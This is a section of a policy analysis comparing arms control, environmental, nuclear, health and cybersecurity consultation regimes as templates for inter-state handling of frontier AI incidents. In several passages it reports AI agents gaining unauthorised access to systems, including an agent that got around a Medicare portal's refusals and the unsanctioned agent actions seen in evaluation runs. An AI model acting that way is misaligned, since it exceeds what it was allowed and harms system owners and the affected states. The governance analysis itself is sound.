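The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and has inspectors, a network of laboratories and an Executive Council of 41 states. Under Article IX(2), a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to supply "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and to explain how that information resolves the matter.

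If the answer is poor, the asking state can go to the Executive Council under Article IX(4). The Council passes on the request and can call for a group of OPCW experts to examine the available information. The state can then ask for a special session of the Council and, if its doubts have lasted 60 days, a session of all the treaty's parties. It can separately request a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the opening request as the treaty's softest instrument for dealing with doubts about compliance.

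Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020 and was flown to Berlin two days later. German military scientists found a Novichok nerve agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding, as did the OPCW. Russia was the first to use Article IX(2) in the case. On 23 September it asked Germany for test results and biological samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

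On 5 October 2021 Britain submitted four questions to Russia on behalf of 45 states. The states asked what Russia had done about the incident, what its investigations had found, what it would do next, and where its talks with the OPCW on a technical visit stood. They treated the case as a possible failure to enforce the chemical weapons ban at home and, as Meier and Kelle note, avoided accusing Russia of using such a weapon. This gave Russia a way to cooperate without admitting to an attempted murder.

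Russia replied within two days with more than 230 pages, mostly correspondence, and its own questions for Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, according to Quinn's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (2021). Among other things, it asked why those countries were "hiding" the formula of the nerve agent. Germany replied that traces on a water bottle from Navalny's hotel room matched those in his body. Sweden, which had tested samples at Germany's request, referred the question about the formula to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021).

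Each side accused the other of giving an empty answer. The United Kingdom (2021) told the treaty's annual conference that Russia's reply "made no attempt to answer the four questions". The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021) acknowledges that the four countries replied on time but calls their responses "bereft of substance". By then the group criticising Russia had grown from 45 states to 55. The exchange produced many documents but no shared account of the poisoning.

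### Later requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

States still use Article IX. In October 2023 a group of them questioned Russia about its use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops. The European Union (2026) said in March that Russia had still not given a plausible explanation.

The Sudan case comes closest to a request by states with no obvious injury of their own. In June 2025, after the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in its civil war, Mauritania asked the Executive Council in a *Note Verbale* (2025) to help clarify the situation. Chad and Benin made similar requests. Chad borders Sudan, but Mauritania and Benin are far away and might have lacked standing under a test of substantial interest.

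Sudan answered, and the Council kept the subject on its agenda. More than a year later, Britain was still calling on Sudan to finish its national investigation and share the findings, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Sudan had announced that investigation in late May 2025, before Mauritania's request, so the procedure did little to start it.

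The most recent known case concerns Navalny's death in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog, in samples from his body. This time they took their request straight to the Council. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) shows that the chairman forwarded it to Russia on 5 March, the day it arrived. Russia, the Netherlands and Sweden were not Council members but spoke in the debate as observers.

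Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, had told the Council that someone in the West might have added the toxin to the samples, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. In May, France sent a further letter about the request and the reply, according to the cover note to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In October, Britain still considered it highly likely that Russia had used the toxin. Moving from a direct request to the Council involved more governments but, as far as the public record shows, did not narrow the disagreement.

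### The Vienna Document and the forces near Ukraine

The Vienna Document, whose current version dates from 2011, is a political commitment rather than a treaty. A state worried about another's troop movements can ask for an explanation, giving the cause of its concern. The other state has 48 hours to reply, and all participating states receive both the request and the reply. Third states therefore learn more than they do at the WTO, where they learn of a complaint but not of the respondent's answer.

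If the reply does not settle the matter, the asking state can request a meeting, which should take place within another 48 hours. Other interested states may attend if invited, particularly those whose forces are involved. The matter can then go to a joint meeting of the OSCE's two main decision-making bodies in Vienna, where all 57 participating states have seats. This can happen about a week after the first private question.

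States had used the procedure during the break-up of Yugoslavia in 1991 and over Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine invoked it again in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. Russia did not attend the meeting on 10 April, and the wider meeting followed on 14 April. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the troops would return to their bases.

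The order of events is weak evidence that the meetings helped. Shoigu described the deployment as an exercise that had achieved its aims, and President Biden had offered President Putin a summit on 13 April, which probably mattered more to Russia than the meetings in Vienna. Russia also left much of its equipment near the border.

Ukraine tried again on 11 February 2022. Two days later its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had not replied, and he asked for a meeting. Russia did not attend. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the same procedure that month to question Belarus about its joint exercises with Russia. On 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, all the participating states were invited to discuss Ukraine's request. The American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, told them Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000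 on 30 January.

Carpenter's estimate was important and correct about the direction of events, but it came from American intelligence, and the United States could have published it anywhere. The procedure provided an audience and a formal record that Russia had declined to explain itself.

### Facts, pressure and refusal

None of the accused states could stop other governments from discussing the matter, whereas a respondent at the WTO can keep a third state out of consultations. Russia's absence in 2021 and 2022 did not prevent the wider meetings, and ten more states joined the criticism even after Russia replied to the 45.

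But when the accused state had the evidence and would not share it, its refusal largely determined what the meetings could find out, and extra participants could only repeat the question. The most useful facts came from other sources, such as the samples taken from Navalny in Berlin and the American count of Russian troops. Governments that attended could compare this evidence with the accused state's explanation, but they did not need a consultation right to obtain it.

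The same would be true of many frontier AI incidents. Hugging Face had records of the July intrusion on its own systems, so a government helping it could have checked an American explanation against them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held the most important records. An AI agreement would also lack an equivalent of the OPCW's laboratories, which can test a sample without relying on either side. Without a trusted body to examine AI agents' records, including more states in consultations might add little.

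Wider attendance did create pressure, sometimes on the state that had asked for the meeting. In 2022, dozens of governments rejected Russia's claims in writing. A state considering a weak accusation about another country's AI system would have to weigh the risk of a similar response. That risk did not deter Russia, though, and Lentzos warns that nothing prevents it from making more such requests. If states did not have to show a stake in the incident, a rival could also use repeated questions to tie up officials or seek technical details about a model. Requiring requests to describe the incident and the evidence for it would screen out some of these without excluding states that had suffered no harm.

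The comparison with arms control may be too pessimistic in one respect. The accused governments faced claims that they had poisoned an opponent, prepared an invasion or run a secret weapons programme. An American official asked about an accident at OpenAI would have less to hide and might want the answer too. Asking a government how it had enforced the rules, instead of accusing it of breaking them, failed with Russia in 2021 but would suit such a case much better. It would work less well if the state's own military or intelligence service had been running the system, or if the government regarded the developer's methods as a strategic secret.

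The WTO studies found that a large number of participants can deter other states from joining when a settlement is at stake. In the arms control cases, there was little to bargain over, and states could add their names to a statement with almost no downside. That may explain why 45 governments signed a set of questions to Russia, while few join a typical trade dispute. It also makes high participation weak evidence that the procedure is working.

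### Consultations that leave no public record

These cases are a poor sample of the consultations states have held. Under the BWC, two parties can discuss a problem informally without telling the others, and Zanders cites an American paper from 2019 that lists private talks and diplomatic notes among the ways to use Article V. If one government asks about a laboratory and receives a convincing answer, neither has much reason to publicise it. A case is more likely to become public when the private answer did not satisfy the asking state, or when that state wanted publicity from the start.

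The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat expected this problem in 1972, before the BWC had taken effect. As Zanders summarises his view, friendly states do not need a formal right to consult, and hostile ones will not cooperate when they use it. The public record fits the claim about hostile states, since Russia was on one side of most of the recent disputes, but it cannot be used to test the claim about friendly ones. It also does not show how often governments answered private questions because a formal procedure existed, since outsiders have no count of the questions asked or of the answers that satisfied the other side.

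An AI agreement could have a secretariat log each request, the date of the reply and whether the asking state was satisfied. The secretariat could publish yearly totals without naming the states or describing the incidents. Researchers would then know what share of consultations end quietly because the reply satisfied the asking state, a figure that is missing for arms control.

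## Consultations owed to states that an accident may harm

Treaties on accidents and pollution reserve consultation rights for states that a danger may affect, whereas an arms control treaty can let any party demand an explanation. An exposed state can request consultations before any harm occurs. The state of origin usually learns of the danger first, so the value of the right depends on what an exposed state can do if nobody has notified it.

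### The International Law Commission's articles

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted 19 articles on lawful activities that risk "significant transboundary harm", such as running a chemical plant near a border. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, so the threshold is lower than the "serious harm" in the IMO's shipping code. The articles also cover activities that have only a small chance of causing a disaster.

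If an assessment shows such a risk, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. Any of these states can then request consultations on how to prevent the harm. All of them must negotiate in good faith, but Pemmaraju (2023), who led the drafting from 1997, stresses in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the affected states have no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account.

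Article 11 deals with a state that has received no notification:

1. The state asks the state of origin to notify it, and documents its reasons for believing that it is at risk. A vague fear is not enough.
2. The state of origin either provides the notification or explains in writing, within a reasonable time, why it does not have to.
3. If the explanation does not satisfy the asking state, it can require prompt consultations.
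4. During the talks, if the asking state requests it, the state of origin must take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

This is a stronger right than the WTO gives to third states, because a state of origin that rejects the claim must still give reasons and hold talks.

Suppose the articles had applied to the Medicare breach, and Australia had wanted American officials to examine how OpenAI tested unreleased models on the open internet. In late September 2026, Australia could have sent them OpenAI's email and the portal's records as evidence. The United States could have answered that the tests posed no significant risk, but it would then have had to discuss that answer with Australia, which could have asked for a pause in the tests. Article 11 therefore helps a state that has some evidence but no cooperation. Before 10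 September, however, Australia had no evidence to send, and the article does little for a state that doesn't know anything is wrong.

Article 17, on emergencies, is more useful to that state. The state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and give them all the relevant information it has. Under the commentary on an earlier article, a government that could not identify every state at risk before it authorised an activity must notify the others once it identifies them. This rule would suit AI agents well, since nobody can list in advance the websites that an agent will enter.

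The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) allow a state of origin to withhold information vital to its national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property. The state must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and possible harm. This exception could cover most of the technical evidence about an AI company's model. If a dispute persists, any party can require an impartial fact-finding commission under Article 19.

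Each state likely to be affected has its own right to talks, and according to the commentary, several might claim it over the same activity. There is no joinder clause, so none of them has a right to attend another's talks.

### Their legal standing, and whether they fit software

The articles are not a treaty. In the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee commended them to governments "once again", asked for more comments on whether to turn them into a convention, and postponed the subject to the session that opens in 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports that Egypt wanted a binding convention, Türkiye preferred guidance, and New Zealand's delegate, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw "little to be gained" from a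 convention. Four years later, a binding duty to notify might have helped Australia with a grievance.

Some of the duties bind states even without a treaty, as customary law. In 2010 the ICJ ruled on two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. As Pemmaraju recounts, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but treated that finding as a sufficient remedy because Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties. That ruling applied a treaty between the two countries, but in 2015, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court treated notification and consultation as part of a state's general duty of care once an environmental assessment has confirmed a risk of significant harm. As in the pulp mills case, though, a government that breaks this duty may face no more than a finding that it did so.

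Article 1 is the larger obstacle for AI because it covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted this limit to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. Under its commentary, the consequence must follow from the physical nature of the activity and not from an intervening decision. A weapons stockpile is covered for the risk that it explodes by accident, but not for the risk that a government uses the weapons.

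An AI agent that shut down a power station would cause physical harm abroad, but the state of origin could argue that running software is not a physical activity. An agent that read and wrote files on a statistics portal would almost certainly fall outside the articles. The limit therefore excludes most AI incidents so far and covers, at most, the worst ones that people fear.

The customary rule against transboundary harm may be broader than the International Law Commission's articles. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argue that it covers large financial losses, corrupted data and damage to private networks. They rely partly on the Trail Smelter award of 1941, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that crossed into the United States. The tribunal referred to "injurious acts" in general, and drew on cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners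 as well as pollution. On their reading, the duty applies even if no state has broken another rule, so it could cover accidents by private AI companies. They also cite the Commission's definition of harm, which includes harm to persons and property. This is weaker support, because the articles separately require physical consequences.

Governments disagree about whether they have binding duties of care in cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias list Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the sceptics. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) traces the compromise that UN expert groups reached. Under a voluntary norm from 2015, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. A 2021 report explained that the norm applies only if a state is aware of the activity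 or has received notice of it in good faith, and that a state does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

By that standard, the United States owed Australia nothing during the weeks when only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Coco and de Souza Dias would add that a state must at least have the laws and institutions it needs to learn of such incidents. If so, the duty might require a government to make AI companies report incidents to it. Triolo thought the US–China channel needed the same requirement for practical reasons.

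The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It took up due diligence as a general subject in 2025, according to its *Due diligence in international law*, and discussed a first report in July 2026. *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (Oyarzábal, 2026) calls the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law. The articles on transboundary harm grew out of work that began in 1978, so governments that want rules for AI incidents soon will have to write them themselves.

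### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged an accident only that evening. By then the fallout had crossed several borders, and governments had lost time they could have used to warn people and check food.

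States responded quickly, adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Convention applies to the activities of private companies as well as governments. It covers an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material may cross a border and affect safety in another state. It does not cover a near miss with no likely release.

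Article 2 of the convention (United Nations, 1986) requires the state of origin to "forthwith notify" states that "are or may be physically affected", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state of origin must also notify the IAEA, which informs the convention's parties and its own members. A state that the country of origin has overlooked can therefore still hear about the accident.

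The International Law Commission summarises in its commentary what the warning must include: the time and place of the accident, its cause and likely development, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring, and the protective measures taken or planned. A similar warning for an AI incident could cover which model was involved, which systems it had reached, whether any copies were still running, and what the developer had done to stop them.

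Under Article 6, a state that has provided information about an accident must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for further information or consultations. The purpose of the request must be to reduce the radiological consequences in the asking state. Questions about where the plume is heading clearly fit, but questions about why a regulator licensed the reactor may not. The duty applies only once the state of origin has begun to share information, so a state that has heard nothing has no procedure like the one in the Commission's Article 11.

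No formal request under Article 6 has come to light in the 40 years since. States may have made requests that remain unknown, because the convention does not require them to publish these. Governments have also had easier ways to get information, including the IAEA, ordinary diplomacy and their own radiation monitors.

The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 shows how these alternatives work when the state of origin is willing to cooperate. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, and the agency passed its reports to other governments. The closest consultations took place outside the convention, between Japanese and American officials who met regularly from late March to coordinate their response. South Korea, which is much nearer, complained in April that Japan had not warned it before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the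 sea. In May the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea agreed to work on notifying one another earlier.

Before Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant in August 2023, South Korea sent experts to inspect the plant that May, and the IAEA found the release plan consistent with international safety standards. China still banned Japanese seafood. The release was planned, unlike the emergency the convention addresses, but in both cases neighbouring states wanted much the same chance to ask questions before the water reached the sea.

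Radiation has a great advantage over AI as a subject for such a treaty because other countries can measure it. Sweden could tell that something had happened without help from Moscow. Australia could not do the same with the Medicare breach, and no government can build a sensor that detects every foreign AI agent. If an AI convention copied Article 6 but left notification to the goodwill of the state of origin, affected states often would not know that they could use their right to consultations.

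### The Espoo Convention and the Danube canal

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, gives a state more leverage when nobody has notified it of a project. Under Article 3(7), a state that expects significant harm from a project in another state can require an exchange of information and discussions on whether that harm is likely. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the question to an inquiry commission. Each side appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a third as president. If one side fails to appoint its expert, a UN official can appoint one instead, so the state of origin cannot block the inquiry by refusing to take part.

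The commission gives an advisory opinion on whether significant harm across the border is likely. Once both sides accept that it is, the state of origin must carry out the full assessment and consultation procedure.

Romania was the first state to use this route to an inquiry. In 2003 Ukraine decided to build a shipping canal through the Bystroe branch of the Danube delta, according to UNN's *Ukraine fulfills Romania's requirements for the construction of the Danube-Black Sea canal*. It wanted its own deep-water route to the Black Sea so that ships would pay less for transit. About 80% of the delta lies in Romania, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Bystroe Canal Hopes Sinking*, and the wetlands are important to millions of migratory birds. Ukraine started work in 2004 without notifying Romania.

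Romania complained to the UN's Economic Commission for Europe the same year. Ukraine replied that the convention did not apply because the work was on its own territory, according to an earlier cable published by Scoop. A government could make a similar argument about an AI test that a company runs on computers within its territory. In January 2005 the two states' experts and an independent expert began the inquiry.

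They reported in July 2006 and rejected Ukraine's argument. All of them, including the expert from Ukraine, concluded that the canal was likely to have "significant adverse transboundary effects". *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal*, published by the international commission that protects the Danube (ICPDR), summarises their reasons. Dredging would change water levels and destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest, and the extra sediment would harm fish downstream.

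The finding established that the convention applied, but it did not stop the canal. ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) reports that at the start of 2008 talks between the two countries had stalled and Ukraine was going ahead with the canal. It also reports a later turn towards cooperation. In May 2008 the convention's parties found that Ukraine had failed to comply. A Council of Europe file (2009) describes Ukrainian monitoring of water, fish and coastal habitats, and steps to carry out the inquiry's recommendations.

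On 26 January 2010 Ukraine sent Romania its environmental assessment, attached to a "final decision" to build the canal. Nine days later Romania objected that the decision was premature because Ukraine had not completed the convention's procedures, according to Romania's comments to the Council of Europe. Romania had wanted the assessment, but Ukraine supplied it only after making the decision it was supposed to inform. The Council of Europe's *Bystroe Estuary Canal* records that a separate complaint under a European wildlife treaty was open from 2004 to 2016.

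In November 2022 the two countries signed an agreement on how to apply the Espoo Convention between them. According to the Ukrainian environmental group EPL, it provides for a joint commission on environmental assessment and sets out procedures for notification, access to documents, consultations and monitoring. UNN reports that a Ukrainian minister has since said Ukraine has met the requirements for assessing the canal's effects.

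The inquiry may have contributed to the agreement by establishing that Romania had a legitimate interest. But the agreement came 16 years later, in 2022, after Russia's invasion had given Ukraine strong reasons of its own to cooperate with a neighbour on the Danube. The inquiry's more certain achievement is its unanimous finding, which Romania obtained even though Ukraine had initially said there was nothing to discuss. Ukraine could hardly dismiss that finding as Romania's opinion.

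An AI agreement could use the same device when a state of origin denies that an incident concerns any other state. The experts would need access to the developer's records, which are harder to obtain than samples of river water. They would also have to work much faster than the Danube inquiry, which took about 18 months even though the convention sets a limit of two months, with up to two more if necessary. In 18 months, an AI company might have retired the model.

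The convention also applies only to listed types of project, such as oil refineries and large power stations. The International Law Commission rejected a list for its own articles because new technology would soon make it outdated, and because the risk of an activity depends on how and where it is done. Both reasons apply to AI. An agreement that listed model types or sizes would need frequent revision, and might still miss a modest model that a company had given broad internet access.

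### The International Health Regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) acts as an intermediary between the state where a health event originates and all other states. The current version took effect in 2007 and binds 196 states. A government must assess a suspicious health event within 48 hours. It must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event does not meet this test, the government may still consult the WHO confidentially, so the system also covers near misses.

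The WHO can also act without a notification. It may take up reports from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the state concerned to verify them. That state has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledge the request. If it refuses to work with the WHO, the organisation may share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough. The procedure can therefore start even if a government stays silent, which solves part of the problem in the nuclear convention.

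Consultations between states come later, and they protect states affected by travel or trade restrictions. Under Article 43, a country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must send the WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. A state that suffers from the restrictions can request consultations to examine those reasons and look for a solution acceptable to both. The state with the outbreak will often make this request, while a state that fears infection relies mainly on the WHO to put its questions.

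COVID-19 exposed weaknesses at both stages. The WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health authority's public statement, not from a notification by the Chinese government. It asked for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO could ask for more information, but it could not enter the country to investigate without permission.

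Dozens of countries then restricted travel from China against the WHO's advice, and many did not send their reasons on time. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and their government promptly reported it. Within days, many countries again imposed restrictions, this time banning flights from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for its good science. No formal consultation under Article 43 over these restrictions is publicly known. The right to consultation was of limited use because dozens of governments acted almost overnight and South Africa would have had to consult each one separately.

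Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. A new committee of member states will promote compliance, but it cannot punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement modeled on the regulations, because many of the leading AI companies are based there and it would often be the state of origin.

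### Whether an AI incident resembles an outbreak

Governments often prepare for a dangerous technology with missiles in mind. A state launches a missile at one target or a few, and leaders have minutes to react. A hotline between two capitals suits this situation, and a third government would mostly hinder them. The US–China incident channel has this two-party form.

The incidents of 2026 have more in common with outbreaks. No government official ordered the agents into the Medicare portal or Hugging Face. Similar behaviour appeared at several companies and reached unconnected victims, and early information from one victim could have helped the next protect itself. Asking about an outbreak is also less accusatory than asking about a weapon. These similarities favour telling many states early and letting a central body collect the reports.

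The resemblance is only partial, however. A virus reproduces by itself and has no owner, while a company normally runs an AI agent on computers that it can switch off. The agent in the Medicare portal did not spread to other portals. The comparison would be much closer if an agent could copy itself between systems, or if someone stole a model's weights and distributed them, because stopping one copy would not then stop the rest.

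Doctors in any country may notice a new disease, but the only record of an AI incident may be on a developer's servers. A power like the WHO's to follow up on unofficial reports would be less useful for AI incidents that produce no such reports, though it would have worked for Hugging Face's public disclosure. The body receiving the reports would also need a way to question companies, probably through their home governments.

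The risks of sharing information also differ. The genetic sequence of a virus helps laboratories everywhere develop tests, but it could also help someone make a weapon. The details of an unpatched software flaw mainly help the operators who must fix it, so other governments may need only a general warning until the fix is in place.

The missile comparison still fits some cases, such as an AI system that interferes with nuclear command, where the two governments involved may need to talk before anyone else hears of it. A nuclear or industrial accident is probably a better guide for an agent that breaks into one site and stops, because the operator is identifiable and only a limited group of states is at risk. An agreement could start with a private warning and include more states if the agent spread or the same flaw turned up elsewhere.

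South Africa's experience may be the part of the outbreak comparison that matters most to a state of origin. If other countries respond to an honest report by banning the company's models, the next government will have a reason to delay its own report. A rule like Article 43 could require those countries to explain their bans and discuss them on request. To avoid South Africa's problem, the rule would have to let the state of origin call one meeting with all of them.

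## What existing and proposed AI agreements provide

None of the main AI treaties, laws and declarations gives a third state a right to join a consultation that others have begun. Most do not provide for consultations about incidents. The closest existing arrangement is a network of cybersecurity teams that only EU members can use. The closest proposal is a draft treaty under which the United States and China could invite other countries into their discussions.

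### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must make sure the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 by the Council of Europe's count.

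The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no date of entry into force.

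Article 25, on cooperation, is the most useful part for a state worried about an incident. It requires parties to exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. Another article exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. The duty to exchange information still applies to exempt research, which matters because many of the incidents of 2026 happened during research or testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of unsanctioned action by agents in ten evaluation runs.

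However, the duty is weak because it applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline. A government could argue that an occasional summary was enough.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must try to settle disputes about it through negotiation or other peaceful means. They can use the Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat. A party outside the dispute would therefore hear about it if it reached the Conference, but has no right to join the negotiations before then. An affected state cannot convene the Conference alone. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks.

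The convention would not have given Australia a warning or a meeting about the Medicare breach. Australia helped negotiate it but is not listed as a signatory in the Dutch database, and the United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it. China did not take part in the negotiations. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the eleven negotiating states from outside the Council of Europe were from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or the East Asian mainland.

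### European Union rules

The EU's clearest duty for governments to warn one another is in a cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, and not in its AI law. NIS2 entered into force in January 2023, and member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, according to Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and public administration. Article 23 sets out two steps:

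1. An organisation that suffers a significant incident sends its national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report a month later. The early warning must indicate, where relevant, whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. The national body informs the other affected member states, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay. It does this where appropriate, and particularly when the incident concerns two or more member states.

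The second step is a true notification between states, and it does not depend on the AI company because the victim makes the first report. But a victim can report only what it has noticed, and Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach. The incident must also be significant, meaning that it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. An incident in which an agent read a few files on a statistics portal would probably not meet that standard.

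NIS2 also contains something close to joinder. Every member state has an incident response team, and these teams form a network. One of the network's tasks is to exchange and discuss information about an incident when a team from a potentially affected state requests it. That state does not have to prove harm, and it can join while other states are already dealing with the incident. However, the participants are technical staff who would be looking for malware and software flaws. The directive does not entitle one government to question another about how it supervises an AI company.

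Countries outside the EU can take part in some of the network's activities if they conclude an agreement with the EU. Australia could seek one, but that alone would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because only the US government had authority over OpenAI.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but its reporting rules in Articles 55 and 73 do not require anyone to warn a government outside the EU. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and national authorities as appropriate. Article 73 requires providers of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, to report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. That authority must then inform the Commission.

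If the agent had entered a Dutch statistics portal instead of an Australian one, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the AI Office, provided it counted as a serious incident. The AI Office could have asked follow-up questions on behalf of all 27 member states. The Netherlands would have had a much better chance of prompt answers than Australia did, but still no right to talks with the US government.

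Outside the EU, governments have few comparable powers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Duties to report incidents usually followed channels built for other purposes and applied to companies that use AI, not its developers. Such reports could help a third state show that an incident had affected it, since its own banks or online platforms would describe the damage. They would contain little information about what the same model had done in other countries.

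### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report to the state within 72 hours.

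OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August 2026. Under a 15-day limit, California would have received a report by 26 August, and under a 72-hour limit, New York would have received one by 14 August. Australia, the affected country, received its email on 10 September, so either state could have known about the breach at least two weeks earlier.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, and the law's provision on deceptive models concerns models that deceive their own developer, whereas this agent got around the portal's refusals. SB 53 also does not provide for combining related incidents that are too small to report individually, a gap that Schwab and colleagues note, drawing on Gomez and colleagues. Dozens of intrusions like the Australian one could therefore go unreported even if together they showed a serious problem.

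A report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia either. The state may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Passing a report to the federal government could still be valuable, because American officials could then send the information through the incident channel or tell an ally, though they would decide whether to tell Australia.

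### The leaders' declaration of September 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, after what its signatories described as recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included Albanese, who had not yet made the Medicare breach public. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

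The declaration asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and greater transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

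The phrase about shared reporting comes closest to a duty to warn other states, but it is ambiguous. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, takes it to mean that governments should report serious incidents to one another. It could also mean that they should feed reports into a common database, perhaps months later and without names. The declaration does not define a serious incident or set a deadline, and it is not binding.

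The third request would lead to meetings when a model crosses a capability threshold. This trigger does not suit most incidents, because an affected state wants to discuss what a model has done rather than what it is able to do. The agent in the Medicare portal exploited an ordinary website flaw, so it may not have crossed any threshold that governments would set. A new model could also cross a threshold in a laboratory without affecting any other country. An institution could use both capability thresholds and incidents as triggers, and the declaration allows this because it asks governments only to explore the idea.

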